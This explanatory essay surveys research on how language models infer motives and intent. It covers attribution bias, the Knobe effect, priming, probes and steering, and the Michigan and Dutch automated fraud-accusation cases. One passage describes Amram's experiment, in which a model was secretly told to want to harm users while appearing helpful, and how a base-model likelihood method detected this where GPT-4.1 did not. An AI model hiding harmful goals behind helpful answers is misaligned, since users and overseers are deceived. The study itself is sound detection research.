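The study covered three main models, Aya-Expanse-8B, Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. The clearest differences were between men and women. For example, the models attributed outcomes to personal causes more often for Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women than for men from the same groups. The models often blamed Russian, French, German, Japanese and Korean people for their own failures. When a prompt described two people failing together, all three models tended to blame each person more than when that person failed alone. Qwen and Llama also gave Sikhs and Buddhists more favourable explanations for success in these paired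 prompts.

The results only partly support Raj and colleagues' conclusion that the models favour dominant groups and marginalise minorities. French and German people aren't obviously marginalised, and the models explained outcomes for both White and Black men mostly by circumstances. With so many combinations of group, setting and model, some differences would also pass a 95% significance test by chance.

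The measure also combines ability and effort, which an investigator needs to separate. An officer who overpays for lack of ability is incompetent, while one who doesn't bother to compare the bids is neglecting a duty, but both explanations raise *d* by the same amount. Raj and colleagues suggest analysing the two separately in future. They also point out that their prompts have no correct answers, so the results show that models treat groups differently but not which explanations are wrong.

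### Harmful and helpful side effects

Researchers can also change what an act leads to. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme, knowing that it will harm the environment and not caring. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reports that 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment, only 23% said he helped it intentionally. The chairman wanted profit in both versions. The difference in people's answers is known as the *Knobe effect*.

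Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the effect in language models using 80 short scenarios. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The models rated how intentional each side effect was from 0 to 10. The researchers tested them before and after *fine-tuning*, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer:

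| Reader | Gap before fine-tuning | Harmful effect, after | Helpful effect, after | Gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |
| People | – | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

The human figures come from only 22 people and 20 of the scenarios, so the comparison is rough. The three smaller models also rated *helpful* side effects as more intentional than people did, which suggests these models overestimate intent in general.

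Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning introduces the bias. They almost eliminated it in these three models by replacing the internal activity at a single layer with activity from the model before fine-tuning. Scores on general tests changed little on average, but Mistral's score on a truthfulness test dropped from 56% to 46%.

The gaps before fine-tuning could also be small because Llama mostly ignored the stories. It rated harmful effects 5.59 and helpful ones 5.35, both close to the middle of the scale. Misunderstanding the task can also hide a bias. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), GPT-3.5 answered in every run that the harmful side effect deserved "a lot of praise".

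People disagree about whether the Knobe effect is an error. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) discusses an account by Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo that is based on social norms. On this account, most people would hesitate to cause harm, so someone who goes ahead anyway reveals more about their attitudes than someone who happens to do good. This reasoning is sound for a real person whose thoughts are unknown. But the story about Bill already states what he knew and that he didn't care, so whether the side effect is harmful or helpful adds nothing about his state of mind.

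The remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "intentionally". If it covers only what a person aimed to bring about, Bill did not cause the harm intentionally, because he aimed only to meet the deadline. Many people also use the word for harm that someone knowingly causes, and fine-tuning may have taught the models to do the same.

This ambiguity could mislead an investigator. Suppose the purchasing officer chose the cousin's firm for its reliable cleaners, knowing that a rival would have to close. A model might say that the officer "intentionally" put the rival out of business, and the investigator might conclude that the officer awarded the contract for that purpose. It would be safer to ask separately whether the officer foresaw the closure and whether the officer wanted it. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024) argues that models may need to be more objective than people about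 this, because most legal systems tie intent closely to culpability.

### Bad luck, mood and wording

Knobe's stories change what the person expected to happen, so they don't test whether a reader confuses bad luck with bad intent. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported that people judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly, a tendency they called *outcome bias*. A similar test for models could use two copies of the purchasing file that record the same award and differ only in whether the cleaners later flooded the town library.

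A model could reasonably become more suspicious after the flood. If corrupt officers tend to choose worse cleaners, a flood is weak evidence of corruption, much as the returned goods were evidence of fraud in the Tellabs case. To test for outcome bias alone, the researcher would have to give the flood a cause that the choice of cleaner couldn't affect, such as a burst pipe.

Material unrelated to the case can make models harsher too. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that negative but irrelevant content increased models' disapproval of other people's behaviour. In *Sparks of Rationality*, researchers steered models toward anger and had them judge cases of negligence. Models that reasoned before answering tended to assign more blame and recommend harsher punishment. When models answered immediately, the effect shrank or reversed in some models.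 Both experiments measured moral judgments, and a model could blame someone more without changing its view of their motive.

How people describe their own conduct also affects how much models blame them. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), models blamed narrators more when the researchers added either self-critical or self-justifying language to their accounts. An innocent officer who wrote a long defence of the award might therefore make a model more suspicious. But a confession or an excuse can also be evidence, and the researchers acknowledge that their changes introduced new evidence along with new wording.

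### Telling a model what to expect

A user can also influence a model's reading by stating a conclusion in advance. Blasilli and Angelini tested this with misleading charts in *True (VIS) Lies* (2026). A chart that exaggerates a trend by cutting off part of its axis may come from a propagandist or from someone who doesn't know how to draw charts. The researchers gave 16 models nine possible explanations, five deliberate and four accidental, and had them rate how much each contributed.

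The prompt had three versions. The first said that the chart might or might not be misleading, the second said that it was misleading, and the third also described what was wrong.

Models gave deliberate deception much higher ratings in the second condition than in the first for 130 misleading charts from a public gallery. Weaker models tended to raise their ratings for all explanations, while larger models raised them mainly for the deliberate ones. But the prompt said only that the chart misled readers, which can result from an honest mistake as well as a lie.

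Some increase may be reasonable, because learning that a chart is misleading rules out the possibility that nothing is wrong with it. The prompt also described the chart as containing "distortions, manipulations, or design choices", and "manipulations" suggests a deliberate act. In the first condition, the models rated intent only if they had decided that the chart was misleading, so ratings could rise more for models that had failed to recognise many charts as misleading. This matters less for GPT-5.4, which had already recognised more than 90% of the gallery's charts as misleading.

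The researchers also used 2,336 posts about COVID-19, half of which had misleading charts. In the first condition, most models called too many charts misleading when asked about intent or persuasive techniques. When asked about persuasive techniques, GPT-5.4 flagged 86% of the misleading charts and 67% of the others. The researchers describe these judgments as unprompted, but the prompt had raised the possibility of distortion, which may have increased the number of false alarms.

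Larger open models varied their explanations less from one type of flaw to another, even when told what the flaw was (rank correlation with size −0.66), though the largest, Kimi K2.5, was an exception. Larger models were not less sensitive to the instruction. Eleven visualisation experts, whose ratings are a point of comparison rather than ground truth, changed their view of the author's intent according to the flaw. They attributed cherry-picked data more to selective reporting, and poor design more to a lack of skill.

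A false hint can outweigh evidence that a model has checked for itself. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a model inspected a database, confirmed that an AI agent had moved all 200 rows correctly, and scored the work 0.99. When the prompt included a false warning from an earlier "expert" check, the model again confirmed all 200 rows but scored the work 0.70 and failed it. The model was judging software rather than a person, but an investigator's note that "the first reviewer found this suspicious" could have a similar effect. Such a note may matter more than an assigned role, since telling a model to act as an FBI agent made little difference in the lie-detection experiments.

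### When a detail is fair evidence

The same detail can be irrelevant in one file and important in another. Changing the officer's surname to Novak should normally make no difference, but it should matter if the winning firm is called Novak Cleaning, because the shared name suggests a family tie. A researcher who swaps names automatically could mistake a sensible inference for bias.

Group membership is harder, because it can be statistically informative and still be an unfair basis for accusing someone. The purchasing file implied a 29% chance of corruption when 2% of awards were corrupt. If 3% of awards by another group of officers were corrupt, the same file would imply a 38% chance for an officer in that group. Even if both rates were accurate, that officer would face more suspicion because of what other people had done. The rates may well be inaccurate, because an agency that investigates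 one group more often will find more corruption there.

The effect a changed detail should have also depends on whether the model is asked about blame or motive. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a theory in which blame for an unintended harm depends on whether the person had a duty to prevent it and was able to. If the officer had recently completed training on conflicts of interest, a model could reasonably assign more blame for an undeclared tie, but the training would be weaker evidence that the officer wanted to enrich the cousin.

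Equal treatment doesn't show that a model is accurate. A model that accused 45% of Emilys and 45% of Tamikas would pass the name test, even if only 2% of them had done anything wrong. Researchers can learn more from paired files by also changing details that *should* matter. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), GPT-4, like people, rated harm as more intended when it was a means to the person's goal than when it was a side effect, and when the person could have avoided it.

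A test of the purchasing file could combine both kinds of change. The model should rate an improper motive as less likely if the winning firm belongs to a stranger, and its answer should stay the same if the name Emily is changed to Tamika. A model that ignored both changes would look unbiased in the name test, but it would be useless to an auditor because its answer wouldn't depend on who owns the firm.

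## What models represent about motives and what they report

If a model's answer doesn't mention an improper motive, the model may not have inferred one, or it may have inferred one and left it out. Leaving it out is plausible because fine-tuning may have taught the model to avoid accusing people. The difference matters to an auditor, because a more direct question might bring out a motive the model had already inferred, but otherwise the auditor would probably need more evidence. Since the answer would look the same in either case, some researchers have looked at the activity inside models instead.

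### Probes and steering

As a language model reads, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. A researcher might collect emails written to hide something and emails written to save time, record the activations as the model reads each one, and find the weights that best separate the two groups:

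score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b

Here the *z*s are the activations, the *w*s are the weights and *b* is a constant. A positive score puts a new email in the first group. The researcher can then compare the probe's result with the model's own answer.

The probe is linear because, as *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) explains, a more complex classifier could reach high accuracy by learning complicated boundaries of its own. A linear probe succeeds only if a straight boundary separates the two groups of activations.

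*Steering* changes the activations while the model is running:

new activations = activations + α × direction

The direction might run from the model's average activation on "save time" emails to its average activation on "hide something" emails, and α sets the size of the shift along it. If the shift makes the model more suspicious, the direction can affect the model's judgment and isn't just correlated with it.

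Neither probing nor steering is conclusive. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), a study of vision models, argues that a linear probe can succeed even on random features if there are enough of them, so high accuracy is weak evidence of how a model organises information. A failed probe can mislead too. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes probes on a small model trained on the board game Othello. The probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white, but 99% accurate at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's. The model had the information, but the researchers had first looked for it under the wrong description. Steering is also unreliable. Its effects varied substantially in a study of 36 models cited in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*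 (2026).

### Why a doctor reported a colleague

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) uses both methods to study how a model explains a whistleblower's conduct. In the scenario, Dr Schmitt bills a health insurer for services that nobody provided. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either keeps quiet or tells the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper.

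Readers rate 12 statements about Dr Bauer's motives from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). There are three statements for each of four motives: duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm. The human ratings came from two earlier samples, of 125 and 742 people. The models answered as simulated members of the German public, matched to those samples by age and gender.

Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, took a more flattering view than people did of a doctor who reported. It rated his concern for others 0.87 to 1.16 points higher, his self-interest 0.87 to 1.24 points lower and his malice 0.47 to 0.97 points lower. Four Claude models from 2026 (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1) also saw more concern for others, less self-interest and less malice, although some of the differences were small. Their ratings of duty were close to people's except when the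 doctor went to the newspaper; those ratings were 0.47 to 1.21 points higher. Wu had support from a research programme run by Anthropic, which makes Claude, but the company had no role in the study.

The same pattern had appeared in five older models tested by Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*. This is how average ratings changed when the doctor reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet:

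| Reader | Wish to harm | Self-interest | Concern for others | Duty | Good character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +0.66 | −0.80 | −0.01 | +2.55 | +1.23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.38 | −3.07 | +3.52 | +3.93 | +2.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.20 | −1.06 | +1.74 | +1.74 | +1.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.15 | −0.73 | +2.60 | +3.62 | +2.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.26 | −0.31 | +0.65 | +0.62 | +0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.49 | −2.76 | +2.15 | +4.95 | +2.21 |

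People thought better of a doctor who reported, but they didn't think he cared more about others, and they suspected more malice. All five models inferred that he cared more about others, and three inferred less malice.

A researcher who looked only at character judgments would have missed this. The models' average character ratings correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with those of the smaller human sample. But each correlation was calculated from only four averages, one for each thing the doctor might do. Llama's correlation was 0.92 even though it rated the character of a doctor who kept quiet (4.09) almost the same as that of one who went to the newspaper (4.08).

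### Motives named in free text

Rating scales name the motives in advance, but an auditor often needs to know which ones a model would mention unprompted. Wu and Shi tested this with a parallel story in which Stephan, who works for an insurance company, learns that colleagues have given customers misleading advice. In an earlier study, 201 people had explained his behaviour in their own words. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each of the four things he might do.

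Overall, 23 of 201 people mentioned a wish to harm, take revenge on or embarrass the colleagues, and this wish appeared in one of Gemma's 400 completions. Depending on what Stephan did, the rate ranged from 8% to 16% for people and from 0% to 1% for Gemma.

The gap doesn't seem to arise because the researchers kept only the first sentence of each completion, though this could have left less room for unpleasant motives. When Stephan reported the matter inside the company, people and Gemma both named about 1.7 types of motive per answer, yet 12% of people mentioned a wish to harm and Gemma never did.

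Gemma could name malice when the text supplied a motive for it. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge against his colleagues, 55% to 93% of completions mentioned a wish to harm. When they instead added a sentence of similar length about Stephan moving his favourite armchair, the figure was 0% to 7%.

However, the armchair affected Gemma's other explanations. When Stephan reported internally, mentions of duty rose from 35% to 72% and mentions of self-interest fell from 44% to 6%. Only the near-absence of malice was stable, so the rest of Gemma's free-text profile does not reliably predict what it would write about another file.

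People never saw the version with the grudge, so it is unclear whether 93% is too high. Someone with a grudge can also report misconduct out of duty. If a model's view of a whistleblower depends this heavily on one sentence, an accused colleague could discredit a report by mentioning an old quarrel.

### What the probes found inside Gemma

To find out whether Gemma inferred malice but didn't report it, Wu and Shi trained one probe for each motive on 70 everyday events. In one event, Tom tells the landlord that the tenant upstairs keeps a dog, which the lease forbids. The facts are the same in every version, including a recent argument about noise, but the last sentence gives a different reason:

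- Tom believes that people should respect rules.
- He worries about the dog, which is alone all day.
- He hopes to get the tenant's larger flat.
- He wants to get the tenant into trouble.

Tom's action never changes, so a probe can't identify the motive from it. Three volunteers who judged the texts agreed with the intended motive 98% of the time.

The researchers then gave Gemma the story about Dr Bauer and applied the probes at the point where it was about to give a rating. They converted the probe's score and Gemma's rating to a common scale:

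index = (score − average for the opposite motive) / (average for the stated motive − average for the opposite motive)

If texts stating a motive have an average score of 6 and texts stating its opposite have an average of −2, a score of 2 gives an index of 0.5. The scale treats duty and a wish to harm as opposites, and likewise concern for others and self-interest. These are the results for the two situations that the researchers had chosen in advance for their main test:

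| Motive | Told the hospital: probe | Told the hospital: rating | Told the authorities: probe | Told the authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

For self-interest and malice, Gemma's ratings did not differ significantly from the internal signal measured by the probe. Wu and Shi conclude that the low ratings reflect a weak signal rather than a darker view that Gemma left unreported. For duty and concern, the ratings were clearly higher than the signal, so Wu and Shi conclude that Gemma reported more virtue than it represented.

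The malice probe detected malice when the story stated that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt, with readings of 0.90 to 1.01. A sentence that only hinted at a grudge raised the probe's reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20.

The result for malice, however, is less clear than the conclusion suggests. In both situations, Gemma's rating was slightly below the probe's reading, which is what suppression would produce. The gaps were 0.12 and 0.15 on the index, or roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points on the rating scale, since one index unit is worth about 2.3 to 2.7 points. Gemma's malice ratings were only about 0.7 points below people's on average. Given the uncertainty, some suppression could therefore have gone undetected.

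The self-interest probe can miss information that Gemma uses when it rates self-interest. When the researchers added a sentence saying that Dr Bauer and Dr Schmitt were rivals for a position, Gemma's rating of self-interest rose by 0.50 on the index, but the probe's reading rose by only 0.03. A low reading from this probe is therefore poor evidence that Gemma detected no self-interest in the original story.

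The high ratings of duty may also have an innocent explanation. An index above 1 means that Gemma gave a higher agreement rating to the statement that Dr Bauer followed "a moral obligation" than to the same statement about people in the training texts who acted out of duty. Reporting medical fraud is a more serious moral matter than reporting a dog, so the ratings may reflect the importance of the duty as well as its strength as a motive.

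### What steering changed

Wu and Shi also tried to move Gemma's ratings to the human level. For each motive, they took the average activations for texts stating that motive and subtracted the average for texts stating its opposite. They then multiplied the difference by α and added the result to Gemma's activations just before Gemma answered.

At α = 0.88, the push toward malice raised the malice rating to the human average. It also cut the gap in self-interest from 0.89 points to 0.06. But it raised the rating for concern for others, which was already 0.53 points above people's ratings, to 0.78 points above them.

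The duty rating was harder to change. Pushing Gemma away from duty had little effect on the rating up to α = 0.8, then lowered it sharply. When the duty rating reached the human level, at α = 0.90, the rating for concern for others was 0.81 points below the human level. No single push reproduced people's ratings of all four motives.

These experiments show that the activations can influence the ratings, but not that Gemma normally uses these directions to judge motives. In an earlier experiment on malice, the direction that best detected the motive, given by the probe's weights, was not the one that changed the rating. Pushing the activations along it hardly affected the rating, and larger pushes stopped Gemma from giving a number at all.

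The origin of Gemma's pattern is also unclear. Raimondi and colleagues could trace the Knobe effect to fine-tuning because they had usable ratings from before and after it. The effect appeared mainly in the middle and later layers. Wu and Shi also tested Gemma before fine-tuning, but its ratings then barely distinguished between texts that stated opposite motives. The internal signal for malice was no stronger before fine-tuning than after, which is mild evidence that fine-tuning had not suppressed it.

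All of the internal results come from one open model reading one scenario. Researchers outside Anthropic can't apply probes to Claude to check whether its similar ratings have the same cause. The probes were also trained on everyday disputes and then applied to medical fraud. According to *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), probes that do well on texts like their training data can be much less consistent on others. Wu and Shi accept that a reading near zero means only that there is no linear signal in the direction they tested.

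### Why the gap is not an error rate

The study shows that people and models rate Dr Bauer's motives differently, but it can't show whose ratings are right, because he is invented and the story gives him no motive. The experiments on blood donation and smoking policy suggest that people tend to overestimate self-interest, so the models could be closer to the truth about real whistleblowers. But the models could also be too charitable, which would fit the truth bias of some models and their failure to recognise misleading company reports.

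This task is an exception because the instructions were for each model to answer as a particular member of the public would, which makes people's answers the right standard. The ratings are therefore wrong as predictions of what people would say, even if they are reasonable judgments of Dr Bauer. An auditor would normally want the model's best judgment, but the instructions didn't call for that.

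The models also did not attribute good motives to everyone. When Dr Bauer kept quiet, Gemma rated him lower than people did on all four motives, including duty and concern for others. In the insurance story, Gemma attributed Stephan's silence to self-interest in every completion, compared with 81% of human answers. Gemma may be partly judging whether an act is admirable and then assigning motives to match.

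This could matter in the purchasing case if the file began with a tip-off from an employee of the lowest bidder. A model with Gemma's tendencies might describe the informant as public-spirited and not mention that their employer wanted the contract. The tip-off could still be true, but the investigator should know about the employer's interest before deciding how much to rely on the informant's claims.

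### Inferring what a sender wants without acting on it

Wu and Shi found that some ratings went beyond what the model represented. By contrast, Kwon (2026) found in *They Infer What You Meant* that a model can represent what a sender wants without acting on it.

In Kwon's messages, someone shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse. An opening sentence indicates whether they want recognition or criticism, and the rest of the message is the same in both cases. Kwon trained probes on some wordings of the opening and tested them on others. The probes identified the sender's intent with 100% accuracy in all six models, whereas a classifier that only counted words did no better than chance. When the message only implied the intent, for example by saying that the object was a birthday present, accuracy was 87% to 95%.

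Three of the models often failed to act on this information. When senders wanted only recognition, these models gave it without offering feedback 57% to 65% of the time, compared with 82% to 93% for the other three. Steering raised Qwen2.5-3B's rate from 65% to 98%, and an explicit instruction raised it to 93%. A vaguer instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%. Telling a model to think about motives can therefore make its responses worse, even though a similar prompt helped when models read sponsored videos.

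Steering also made the models less likely to criticise work when the sender had asked for criticism. For Qwen2.5-3B and a larger Qwen model, the share of such senders who got feedback fell from about 80% to about 10%. When Kwon repeated the experiment with people who wanted either sympathy or practical help, probes could still detect the intent, but steering worked no better than pushing the activations in random directions.

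The models were small, and the people who sent Kwon's messages wanted to be understood. An officer who writes "keep this simple" to hide a family tie doesn't want the reader to understand the motive, so accuracy on Kwon's messages doesn't establish accuracy on messages written in bad faith.

A similar gap appears when researchers examine only models' answers. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, report that Llama-3.1-8B identified characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted what they would do next only 28.9% of the time. Each question had two options, so the model did considerably worse than guessing. Reminding it of the character's mental state raised its prediction accuracy to 63.2%.

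### Whether internal signals detect more than answers do

If models represent more than they report, investigators might do better to use the models' internal signals directly. The closest evidence about people's intentions comes from research on detecting harmful requests to chatbots. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found a direction in the internal activations of each of 12 models that separated harmful from harmless requests, using only 100 labelled examples of each kind.

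The same paper warns that a classifier can have a high ROC-AUC and still perform poorly in practice. One classifier already in use had a ROC-AUC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful requests when its false-positive rate was 1%. If 10 requests in 1,000 were harmful, it would catch three and wrongly flag about ten harmless ones. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) found that, at the same false-positive rate, the internal signals it tested caught fewer harmful requests than the models' own refusals did.

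Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, obtained much better results with another method, but studied the hidden intentions of AI models rather than people. Amram secretly instructed a model to want to harm the user while behaving helpfully, and had it answer everyday questions about honesty. Amram then removed any answer that looked suspicious and tested whether other methods could still tell the remaining answers from those of a model without the secret instruction.

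The method uses a *base model*, one that has not been through fine-tuning. It calculates how probable each answer would be after a description of an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user, and after a neutral description:

evidence = log P(answer | harmful description) − log P(answer | neutral description)

This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which a reader of the purchasing file needs but usually has to guess. Adding up the evidence from 30 answers gave a ROC-AUC of 0.94. When Amram asked GPT-4.1 to classify the answers, it scored 0.48, about the same as guessing, and the model that had written the answers scored 0.36.

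An investigator could try the same calculation on an officer's emails, comparing a description of an honest official with one of an official who favours relatives. But the method may depend on quirks in how models write when they have secret instructions. A description that mentioned only "a hidden intention" also picked out answers from a model that was told to love owls and had been given nothing to hide. Amram concludes that this general description mostly detected that a model had *some* extra instruction. The ratios also tended to overstate the evidence, and correcting them required sample answers written under each hypothesis. An investigator would therefore need some emails from when the officer was known to be honest and others from when the officer was known to be corrupt.

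## Cases in which automated systems accused people

Governments used software to accuse people of dishonesty well before language models could read a case file. Two well-documented cases come from Michigan and the Netherlands. The people accused had a great deal to lose, and officials later reviewed many of the accusations and counted the mistakes.

### How Michigan's software found intent

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. Under state law, a claimant commits fraud only if an intentional and material misrepresentation or omission leads to an overpayment. Payment records can show an overpayment but not the claimant's intent. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how the software went from an overpayment to a conclusion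 about intent.

MiDAS compared claimants' reports with the wages that employers declared each quarter. When an employer gave only a quarterly total, the software spread it evenly over the 13 weeks. If a worker earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, lost the job, and truthfully claimed benefits for the other nine, MiDAS would record earnings of $400 in every week, and all nine claims would look false.

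The software then sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. The second question had eight possible answers. MiDAS recorded intentional fraud if the claimant chose "I needed the money", or said that someone else had filed or reported for them, even if they had denied intent when answering the first question. It did the same if the claimant didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post.

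Honest and dishonest claimants are about equally likely to say they claimed benefits because they needed the money, so this answer is almost no evidence of deceit (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). Treating it as proof confuses a person's reason for claiming with whether they lied.

Failure to answer a questionnaire was also weak evidence of fraud, because an honest person might never have seen it. MiDAS posted many questionnaires to online accounts and sent an email that didn't mention fraud. It mailed others to old addresses, even after earlier letters had come back. It also reviewed claims from the previous six years, so many of the people it wrote to had stopped drawing benefits and had little reason to check their accounts.

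According to the court, the software could not determine whether a claimant had intended to mislead anyone. Staff could step in at most stages, but they could also base their decisions on the same if-then rules. One contractor had recommended automation partly to "reverse the Agency culture", in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought such findings were too harsh on claimants. That reluctance may have been the agency's main safeguard against false accusations.

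The penalty for an overpayment of $500 or more was four times the amount overpaid. Patti Jo Cahoo, who hadn't answered the questionnaire, received a demand to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. The notice said that her actions "indicate you intentionally misled and/or concealed information", without explaining how. Cahoo said she was unaware of the questionnaire, although someone had opened her online account 22 times before the agency reached its decision. Even if she had seen it, failing to answer wouldn't show that she had lied two years earlier.

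### How often MiDAS was wrong

MiDAS is best known for a 93% error rate. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported this figure from the state's first review, which covered only some of the cases. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records suggesting one reason for the errors, a fault in importing data that left the software without some of the information it needed. Similarly, the state auditor found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But people with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the auditor's figure doesn't measure the error rate among everyone accused.

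The fullest count is in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It covers 62,784 cases in which the claimant hadn't appealed:

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Reversed | Upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer program | 40,195 | 85% | 15% |
| The program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 56% |
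| All cases | 62,784 | about 70% | about 30% |

The last column is the system's precision, as judged by the agency that made the accusations. The investigators' findings held up far more often, but the cases that reached them may already have had stronger evidence, so the difference doesn't measure how much human review helped.

It is also unclear how much the computer decided alone. The agency's review attributes 64% of these cases to the program, but the federal court cites an agency estimate that only about 14.8% of fraud findings from the period might have resulted from what claimants' lawyers called "auto-adjudication". The two figures presumably rest on different definitions, since a staff member clicking a button to confirm that no reply had arrived could count as human involvement.

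Reviewers sometimes reversed a finding without establishing that the person was innocent. They overturned every finding that rested on an unanswered questionnaire. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017), published three months before the final count, gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases where staff had been involved. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter. Reviewers reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which were often difficult to obtain, so some people who had lied probably benefited. In another 15%, reviewers learned something new by contacting the claimant, which the agency could have done before accusing anyone.

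According to the final review, most of the reversed cases involved people who had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to commit fraud. MiDAS therefore often identified real overpayments but wrongly attributed them to fraud. A test that scored only whether it found overpayments would have made it look much more reliable than it was.

### What the courts decided

The litigation was mostly about whether people had a fair chance to defend themselves, so no judgment provides an error rate. In 2015 the US Department of Labor found that Michigan had broken federal law, partly by finding wilful misrepresentation without having staff assess credibility and intent. The state agency stopped using automatic fraud decisions that August, and in 2017 it settled one lawsuit by agreeing to review the old cases.

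Another lawsuit began with Grant Bauserman, whom the agency accused of deliberately misleading it and told to pay $19,910. Bauserman protested on time, but the agency still took his tax refund. It later concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits and concealed nothing. Four of the seven Michigan Supreme Court justices held in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people could sue the state for money damages over such violations of due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment before losing property. At that stage the court had to assume that the claimants' allegations were true, so it didn't rule on how MiDAS had treated everyone else.

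The state agreed to pay $20 million, and a court gave final approval to the settlement in January 2024, according to the State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) gives the agency's figure of about 40,000 people wrongly accused, but the settlement covered only those who had lost money without an opportunity to be heard.

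Cahoo's federal lawsuit was less successful. The district court refused to let the claimants sue as a group because MiDAS had treated them in different ways. In 2023, an appeals court ruled that two agency supervisors were immune from the remaining claims. In its opinion, which appears in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the court found only that no earlier case had clearly established that the questionnaires and notices were unconstitutional. It left open whether they were.

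### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, software selected some of the childcare allowance claimants who were checked, but tax officials made most of the accusations. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, describes how small errors in claims led to ruinous debts.

Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If they underpaid or a signature was missing, the tax authority could reclaim the whole year's allowance. In a hypothetical case, a parent who received €10,000 and paid €100 too little could owe €10,000. The law didn't explicitly require this. In 2009 the government's lawyer advised judging each case on its merits, while calling the stricter approach "arguable". Officials chose the stricter approach because they believed they were dealing with fraudsters, and the highest administrative court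 accepted it until October 2019.

Officials also decided whether a debt was due to "malice or gross negligence". Parents with this label couldn't get a repayment plan based on what they could afford. They had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, and those who couldn't might lose a car or a home. A common reason for the label was that parents had reported late that their childcare had stopped, which could be due to forgetfulness as well as dishonesty.

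Officials may also have treated the size of a debt as evidence of intent. A memo from February 2016 proposed clearing a backlog of 7,000 requests for repayment plans by giving the label automatically, without any checks, to parents who owed more than €3,000. The inquiry couldn't establish whether officials had adopted the proposal. Parents on low incomes received the largest allowances, so such a rule would have treated poverty as a sign of malice.

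Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received the label from 2012 to 2019. A random check later found it unjustified in 94% of cases by the standards of 2020. That 94% includes cases in which officials hadn't properly recorded a reason or hadn't told the parents what it was, as well as cases without clear evidence. Some of these parents may therefore have acted dishonestly, even though the accusation lacked adequate support.

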